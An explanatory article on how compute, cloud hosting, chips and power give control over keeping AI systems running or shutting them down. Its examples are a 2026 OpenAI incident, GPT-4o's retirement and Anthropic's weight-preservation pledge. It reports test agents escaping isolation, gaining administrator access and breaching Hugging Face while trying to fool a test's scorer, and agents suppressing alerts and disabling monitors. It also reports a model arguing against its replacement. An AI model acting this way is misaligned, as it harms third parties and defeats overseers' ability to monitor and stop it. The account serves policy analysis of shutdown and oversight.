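# Control of computing power and hosting as a means of keeping AI systems running or shutting them down

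## What keeps an AI system running, and who can stop it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as ChatGPT or Claude is software that needs machines, electricity and a network connection to run. The companies that supply these can keep the system running or shut it down, and so can a government with authority over those companies. People who fear dangerous AI want a dependable way to stop it, while businesses and states that rely on AI services fear that a supplier or a foreign government will cut them off. Both concerns depend on who supplies what the system needs and how much would keep working if one supplier stopped.

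### From chip to user

An AI developer (a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic) makes a model by training it. Training software passes huge quantities of text, images or other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in that network, called weights, to improve the results. The finished weights are a set of computer files, and anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable machines can run the model. Running it to answer requests is called inference.

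Both stages use compute, or processing power. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors built for the calculations of AI models. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, while a single running copy of the finished model needs perhaps a few dozen, according to an estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Serving the public takes many copies at once, however, so the total is large. As early as 2021, Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90 per cent of its AI workload.

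The chips reach a developer through a chain of firms. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make chips designed by Nvidia and others, and data-centre operators install the chips by the thousand in buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling. Most developers rent at least some of their machines from a "hyperscaler", one of the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A customer rents through a cloud account, which consists of the contract and the credentials for using the provider's machines. The provider can suspend this account. Hosting means supplying the machines that run a model and the network through which users reach it.

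Users are at the far end of the chain, often along with a deployer, a company that has built a product on somebody else's model. Many of these products are agents, systems that act through tools such as e-mail, a web browser or a payment service. An agent has two parts. The model only issues requests, such as to send an e-mail, and a separate, conventional program holds the e-mail account and carries them out. Stopping one part leaves the other running, and Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the two ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms.

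### Continuity and the kinds of stop

Continuity is a system's ability to keep running or to restart after a stop. It requires weights, powered chips, and access, meaning a network route and an account through which requests come in. Losing any of these stops the service, but how hard it is to restore depends heavily on which one was lost.

The mildest outcome is restricted access, where some users, or all outside users, lose the model while it keeps running for others, perhaps the developer's own staff. If the operator stops inference altogether, nobody can use the model, but the weights are intact and the operator can restart it on the same machines. A developer may also store the weights and use the chips for other work. The model then sits idle, possibly for years, and somebody has to find chips for it before it can run again. Only deleting every copy of the weights rules out a restart.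 Shutdown usually means stopping inference or training without deleting anything, so whoever holds the weights can nearly always bring the model back.

### Where a stop can take hold

Perez lists six places where someone can stop a running agent, from the model down to the electricity supply. A supplier can also act before any of these by closing the customer's account.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | What a stop there does | How it can fail |
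|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Developer, or the cloud company that sells the model | Customers can no longer send requests | The model runs on, and a customer may reach it through another supplier |
| The model's output | Developer | The model produces nothing new | Other systems may still carry out instructions already issued |
| Tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses, for instance, its browser or payment account | The program may retry, or find another tool |
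| Server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program stops | It can start again elsewhere |
| Data-centre servers running the model | Developer, or a cloud company that runs the model itself | The model stops answering | The agent's program keeps going, with tool requests already sent |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | The operator cannot get processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not what the chips then do |
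| Power | Utility or data centre | The machines on that site go dark | Logs may be corrupted, and effects elsewhere remain |

Most of the failures in the last column happen because the activity has already spread beyond the point where it is stopped. Stopping a system at any layer does not undo the messages it has sent, the orders it has placed or the database records it has changed. The list is also incomplete. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents under test communicated through a shared repository of software components, although they should have been isolated from one another. Perez counts that channel as another place where the activity could have been stopped.

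Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that disconnecting a model that runs on known infrastructure, or revoking its permissions, is often practical and effective. But they object that this depends on people noticing the danger in time, tracing it to components they can reach, and interrupting those components without creating a worse hazard. That becomes harder when several instances run on machines belonging to different organisations, or when essential services depend on the system.

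The concern that a shutdown could create a worse hazard grows towards the bottom of the table. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) grades the responses to an AI that is working against human control. It begins with closer monitoring and targeted isolation, and reserves splitting networks and denying compute for more serious incidents. Cutting power or industrial production is for the gravest incidents, where the authorities would accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. A widespread power cut could, for example, disable life-support equipment. The controls near the top of the table are precise but fairly easy to evade. Those lower down are harder to evade, but they affect everyone who shares the building or the grid, so nobody is likely to cut power to a region because one customer's agent is misbehaving. Legislators have also mostly focused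 on the upper layers. Of the forty legal and policy instruments that Perez surveyed, none in force provides for a halt at the servers, the chips or the power supply.

### Why compute attracts regulators

The lower layers are blunt, but they appeal strongly to governments. The standard argument for using them comes from Sastry and colleagues, who credit T. Hwang with an earlier, less detailed treatment in 2018. They argue that compute has four properties that the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) do not share to the same degree.

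Compute is detectable because large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. One system of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon had announced would draw an estimated 25 megawatts or more, excluding cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and need permits and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. This is possible because a chip is a physical object and two users cannot have the same processing time. Nobody can restrict a published algorithm in this way, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

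Chips can also be measured. An inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second, but there is no comparable measure of a research team's talent. Few firms are involved in making chips. In early 2024, ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactured the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs. These market shares date from the time of the argument, which included the caveat that such facts could change.

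Governments could use these properties to see who is developing what, to steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules, including by shutting systems down. If investigators can trace harmful output to a particular model, a regulator could work with the compute provider to stop the model immediately and find out who was running it. Sastry and colleagues compare this to how authorities deal with anonymous websites that sell illegal drugs, where often the best they can do is shut down the server.

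The four properties belong to the hardware, and a finished model lacks most of them, which complicates shutdown. The paper rates compute "high" on all four, but rates a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. A single copy runs on relatively few chips, and people can copy or steal the weights. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who also co-wrote that paper, note that operators can see how many chips a customer uses, when, and with how much internet traffic. Inference for the public needs constant traffic, while training usually reads data stored on site. An operator may therefore be able to tell the two apart, but identifying the model is harder.

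Heim and colleagues also concede that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, which makes that ability harder to detect and to withhold. But they argue that the most capable models will stay in few hands for as long as extra compute keeps adding capability. This seems right for the frontier, but it doesn't help control specialised systems that needed little compute from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training compute of models like GPT-4. Control of compute therefore works well on large training runs and services with millions of users, but poorly on a single copy running on a modest cluster.

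### One model in three places

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larch runs its model in its own data centre and also sells it through two cloud companies, North and South, on different terms.

Some cloud companies run a developer's model themselves. Amazon does this with its Bedrock service, copying the developer's software into accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates and that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Data protection*. In other arrangements, the cloud company supplies the machines and handles billing, while the developer operates the inference. Claude on Microsoft's Azure cloud is run this way, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

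Suppose South suspends Larch's account. Inference stops on South's machines but continues at the other two sites. Customers who have an account with Larch or North can move their work there. This kind of switching is ordinary in the business. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* tells customers that the service's capacity is separate from that of Bedrock and of Anthropic's direct service, and that they can fail over from one to another. But Larch has lost chips, and the two remaining sites may not have enough to handle the extra load. Customers who had access only through South lose it until they open an account elsewhere. If North had instead suspended a single customer, only that customer would have lost access, and the model would have kept running at every site.

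If Larch decides to withdraw the model, it can stop inference in its own building and on South's machines. It cannot log in to North's accounts, so it depends on North to stop inference there, whether under the contract or as a favour. Once North complies, no customer gets an answer from any of the three. The weights remain in Larch's storage, and in North's until North deletes them. A withdrawn model can return quickly. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide on 12 June 2026 after a US government order and had restored access by 1 July. Withdrawing the model also doesn't shut down the software that deployers built on it. A bookkeeping agent that used Larch's model to prepare payments still has its program running and its bank credentials in place, and the withdrawal does not reverse payments it sent that morning.

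If someone else has a copy of the weights, whether through theft or because Larch once published them, that copy keeps running even if Larch, North and South all stop. Its holder needs a few dozen chips, a supply of power and some way for users to connect, which is far less than Larch needed for training. If the holder rents the chips, the rental company can still end the arrangement, provided it knows or can find out what its customer is running. If the holder owns the chips, the remaining ways to stop the model are to cut the network connection, cut the electricity, or have the government with authority there seize the equipment, and that government may be the holder. Deleting the weights at Larch and North would not help, and would leave the holder of the outside copy as the only party able to run the model.

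## OpenAI's halts of its own systems in 2026

A developer can stop its model directly if it runs the machines itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its research systems reached the internet and hacked another company. OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and, over the next three months, twice paused work on its most advanced models. Although part of the research environment ran on a commercial cloud service, OpenAI administered the machines and needed nobody's permission to switch a model off.

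### The July break-in

The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public with more safeguards, and on a research model that only a few employees used. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to the research model.

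The isolation had been failing since May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in a shared software repository and some of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this as it happened. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the repository offline, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the repository down, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

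Agents had internet access again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production server instances and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after getting into the first instance.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best figures for the number of agents. Two staff members at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, carried out the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 took part in the attack. Many of these had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that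 scored the test. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were behind it. It is hard to say how much its own defences did to end the attack, because many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

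OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its own connection to the break-in separately. On 19 July a monitor flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, where agents were gaining access they should not have had. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began. OpenAI made the link public on 21 July.

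### Shutting the model down

The first steps came on 20 July. In the early hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked all runs of ExploitGym that day.

Stopping the research model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down and the weights locked. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI took nine days to find every running version of its own model on systems it administered, and a regulator or a cloud company would start with much less information.

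OpenAI kept the model's weights, so it could still restart the model. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. As a side effect, METR's outside investigators could not question the model that had done most of the damage.

The agents had also left keys in OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these keys and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected cluster as well as halt the agents.

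### The August and September pauses

OpenAI disclosed the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's own rules require safeguards during development as well as at release.

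OpenAI had already imposed a broader halt inside its research clusters. Immediately after the incident, it suspended inference by frontier models (the most capable ones) in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let jobs resume one at a time, once each met new requirements. Smaller training runs went ahead, and the incident did not interrupt the company's public products. The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August.

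Jobs could restart only with stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems. OpenAI also began to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference it covered. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

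A month later, staff missed that deadline by a wide margin. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it ought to stop. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

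The agent had done little harm. It was trying to identify the writer of a blog post, and most of its questions concerned that task. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. But the company had approved the run on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, and this was the first such failure since it had tightened security. OpenAI therefore paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause did not cover less capable models.

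OpenAI would not restart training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break its own defences. It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the escape, and abandoned training of the model involved. It resumed training the other models on 1 October without internet access, as reported in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

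At about the same time, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the pause did not cover. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without asking the user.

### A halt within 35 seconds

The two and a half hours in September showed that OpenAI needed a more dependable way to end a job. On 9 November, the company introduced a system called Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

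A research job, such as a training run or an evaluation, is a program that repeatedly requests output from a model. When a researcher starts a job, it registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. The job sends this identifier with every request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips. Before answering each request, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once a researcher or an automatic monitor has ended the job, the engine rejects its requests.

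Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one job can draw on several models and one engine can serve many jobs. The order applies to the job's identifier, so it cuts the job off from every model at once and leaves other people's work running.

OpenAI put the control in the engines because researchers write the programs for their own jobs and change them constantly. All research inference passes through a few kinds of engine, so a badly written job cannot bypass the check by accident. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse all requests. At launch, this safeguard covered only research on frontier models, with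 other research due to follow within days.

Control Room acts only on the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own program may keep running after the cut-off. The program can get nothing more from a model through the controlled engines, however. The system covers only research, and OpenAI has separate means of taking down the models it serves to the public. OpenAI has published no independent test of the 35-second figure and no count of false alarms.

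The ability to halt the systems within 35 seconds of an order would probably have made little difference in the days after the July break-in, because for nine days nobody knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but it could not tell whose model was attacking, so it did not know whom to ask for a halt.

By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew which test was producing the suspicious activity. They could have ended the test two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but they had judged that unnecessary. A faster way to shut it down would not have changed that judgement, though a rule requiring them to stop the test might have.

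OpenAI has responded by improving its monitoring. It replayed the recorded July activity through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This test may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI had already studied the incident closely. The September alert is better evidence because it came during a live run, within 15 minutes. Together, the two results suggest that OpenAI can now often notice an escape in time to stop it, provided that the alert leads to an order to halt.

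### Relying on developers to stop themselves

There is a good practical case for leaving the power to shut down a system with its developer. OpenAI knew its own systems, could read the logs and could act without invoking a contract or going to court. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw it misbehave in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused staff access, then restored some of it after adding new tests and monitoring. It also decided to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, at an obvious commercial cost.

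OpenAI's record on timing is worse. On 27 June and again on 20 September, an alert reached people who could have stopped the run, but the run continued. Both later pauses came after an escape.

Pausing is also expensive. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", which its competitors did not face. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that this left Anthropic with the strongest position at the top of the market, and suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its own next large models. Unless rivals also hold back, each extra week of a pause costs the pausing company more. The heads of both companies had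 called for a general slowdown by then, but President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

This gives a developer a reason to settle for a narrow repair. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that during the September pause, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would "slap a Band-Aid on this" and restart, or would find the root cause. OpenAI did more than close the one gap, since it cut frontier training off from the live internet entirely. But OpenAI itself had set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

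OpenAI itself has the authority to make such decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. In both June and September, though, the difficulty arose much lower in the company, among on-call staff who had no clear instruction to stop. OpenAI had promised in its August report to settle who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it, but in September staff were still unsure whether to stop the run.

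Control Room takes part of that decision away from people, because the automatic monitor can order a halt itself. This should help when staff hesitate, but it makes the monitor critical, since a halt system that waits for an alert offers little protection if an agent can prevent the alert. California's attorney general has pointed out that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

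Outsiders have seen only part of this. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. The questions did not cover whether the safeguards or OpenAI's planned repairs were effective, so the investigators did not examine how well the company had stopped its own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. There was so much material that the team had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading, and METR said that it could not rule out misleading analysis. Before it agreed to these terms, METR had called for deeper inquiries that would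 trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies address the cause. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

California is trying to impose an outside check on OpenAI through the courts. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation.

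The complaint also states that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number came from OpenAI and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* makes clear. It shows how much the state depends on the company for evidence. Litigation of this kind can punish a developer or change its habits, but it cannot interrupt an attack, since the suit came four months after the break-in.

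OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement carried by AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's detailed published reports, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. The company also maintains that the protections on its public products would have caught the July behaviour, which arose in a test with some safeguards deliberately removed. That distinction is fair for customers, but protections on public products would not have helped Hugging Face, which the agents attacked from inside the test.

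In a policy statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed a California bill on independent safety assessments. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed the incident, would go further by legally requiring the ability to shut systems down. No court has yet ruled in California's suit on whether OpenAI broke the law.

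## Retired models and stored weights

OpenAI stopped its research model in an emergency, but developers take most models out of service routinely, on a date they announce in advance. The developer stops hosting the model and uses the chips for something newer. The industry calls this retirement, and calls a model "deprecated" when it still works but is due to be retired. A developer can retire a model without deleting its weights.

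### GPT-4o's two removals

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), and many users grew fond of its warm, chatty manner. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o and in large numbers during a Reddit question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying subscribers soon had the model back. OpenAI had kept running GPT-4o for software developers, whose programs use a separate channel called an application programming interface (API), which helped it restore the model.

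Lai (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 13 per cent described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27 per cent described being attached to it as a companion. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Lai argues that the loss of choice turned these private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights.

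Wu followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an established relationship, 31 per cent its style and the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two headings. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, so the two studies describe committed campaigners and can't show how many ChatGPT users felt the same way.

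After GPT-4o returned, users who selected it could still get answers from another model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation.

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any further removal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added ways to adjust their tone. It added that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let OpenAI concentrate on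 the models most people used.

For a service with 500 million daily users, 0.1 per cent would be 500,000 people. Campaigners also disputed what the figure showed, pointing out that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that users without a subscription could not choose GPT-4o. The figure therefore measures how many people sought the model out under those conditions, probably fewer than would have used it had it been as easy to reach as GPT-5.

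GPT-4o disappeared from OpenAI's other services more slowly. Business and education customers could use it inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In the API, OpenAI offered several fixed, dated versions and one that changed to match ChatGPT. It withdrew the changing version on 17 February 2026 and never issued a dated copy of it. Developers could no longer get GPT-4o as ChatGPT users had known it in 2025, although older versions were still running. OpenAI will shut down the last two dated versions on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice of that shutdown, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

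Over time the campaigners asked for less. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. A February petition for OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research, which would have let other people host the model, had only 472. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not replied. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reports that some users had built imitations before the February deadline. Without the weights, these users could copy GPT-4o's manner but could not run the model.

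### The cost of storing a model and of serving it

Honoring a promise not to delete a model costs its developer very little, but a promise to keep it running requires dedicating expensive machines to it. A model can answer requests promptly only if its weights are in the fast memory of AI chips, because the chips read the weights again for every word or part of a word they generate. Reading them from a disk each time would be far too slow.

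Leading developers seldom publish the size of their models, so this estimate uses a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), each taking up two bytes. The files total two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 25 chips. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, so running the model requires four servers with 32 chips in total, which leaves 560 gigabytes for the conversations in progress. The prices below are assumed round numbers.

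| | In storage | Ready to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 2 terabytes of disk space | 32 chips |
| Assumed price | $25 per terabyte per month | $2 per chip per hour |
| Cost of one copy for 30 days | $50 | $46,080 |

Serving the model costs about 900 times as much as storing its weights. Using one byte per parameter would halve both costs. Two backups of the files would add $100 a month, while a second running copy, to keep the service going if a server failed, would add $46,080 a month.

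The 32 chips also cost the same whether or not anyone sends a request. Each request costs less than half a cent if they handle ten million a month, but $4.61 if they handle ten thousand. A model that few people use is therefore expensive to keep for the amount of use it gets, even though those people may need it badly.

Retiring a model saves less than the full cost of serving it, because users who move to a newer model need chips there too. The developer mostly recovers idle capacity, along with the engineering time spent keeping the old model working as the chips and surrounding software change. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models.

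The cost is still modest for a large developer. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 20 retired versions of Claude. If each were as big as the imaginary model, running one copy of each would take 640 chips and cost about $920,000 a month. However, one copy of each could serve only a limited number of people, and those chips would not be available for anything else. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones.

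A developer could reduce the expense by loading an old model only on request and making the user wait, or by charging a customer for chips reserved to run it. OpenAI tells developers who build on its models that they may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. That could suit a company with a product to maintain, but it would not help someone with a monthly ChatGPT subscription.

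### Anthropic's promise

In November 2025, Anthropic made the kind of promise that GPT-4o's supporters later requested from OpenAI. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic listed no exceptions, not even for a released model that turned out to be dangerous. But a research model that only a few employees used, like the one OpenAI locked away in July, might not count as being in significant internal use. Anthropic also did not settle who would receive the weights if the company failed. It promised only to store them. It wants to be able to make past models available again, but has not promised to.

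Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about the development and use of future models, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview procedure and published a support page for people changing models.

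Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic formally retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it running for all paying users of its Claude app and for API users who applied, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its interview, Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to post weekly essays by the model for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them.

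Anthropic chose Opus 3 because users and researchers particularly valued it, but did not commit to treating other models the same way. By 30 November 2026 it had retired seven more, including Opus 4.1, which had been out for a year. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Its retirement dates apply only to the services it operates. Amazon sets its own dates for Claude on Bedrock, and Google sets them for the Claude service it manages, so a model can stay available longer with one host than with another.

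The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* is sceptical of the Opus 3 arrangements and describes the line between philosophical caution and marketing as increasingly blurry. The blog's essays do make good publicity, but continued access to Opus 3 has practical use for people who work with the model or study it.

### Whether to keep old models

Some people wanted GPT-4o gone because they thought it was harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-5, GPT-4o and other older models*). Families began suing the company in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. That month a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts under the name roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". VentureBeat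 reported a related argument that the movement to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

This argument is hard to test, since people also protest when they lose a tool that works well. OpenAI did not mention safety when it announced the retirement. It kept selling GPT-4o through the API, which suggests that safety was not the deciding reason, unless the company thought the danger lay mainly in personal conversations on ChatGPT. The coalition that wanted the weights published cited OpenAI's 2024 assessment, which rated the model a low risk for hacking, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings do not cover the harm alleged in the lawsuits, which concern the effect of long conversations on vulnerable people. If that harm is real, no one could withdraw the model once its weights were published.

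The research case for preservation is less contentious. Scientists need old models to compare with new ones, and retiring a model can cut a study short. Stored weights let the developer's own staff continue this work, but outside researchers can't use them until the developer runs the model again or shares a copy.

Anthropic's two further reasons concern the models themselves. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no other options, it engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". A model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to resist a shutdown. Anthropic hopes to reduce the risk by promising to keep the weights and by training models to respond to retirement more calmly. It has not published a test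 of whether the promise itself changes a model's behaviour.

The other reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Anthropic calls this its most speculative concern and says it remains uncertain about its models' moral status. In its interview, Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with its retirement and that it hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. Anthropic cautions that such answers can depend on the setting and on how much the model trusts the company.

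In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) objects to retirement itself. Starlight wrote the essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs but published it unfinished and without the group's review. It presents evidence that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, while newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company, though a developer that trains its models to accept retirement could see the change as a success. The developer cannot easily settle the matter by interviewing a model, because it also trained the model to answer.

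## Anthropic's data-centre lease from SpaceX

Storing a model's weights is cheap, but running the model takes chips, and Anthropic rents a large share of its chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. It now develops Grok, a chatbot that competes with Claude, and rents out data centres to other developers. From early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements with 90 days' notice.

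### The May agreements

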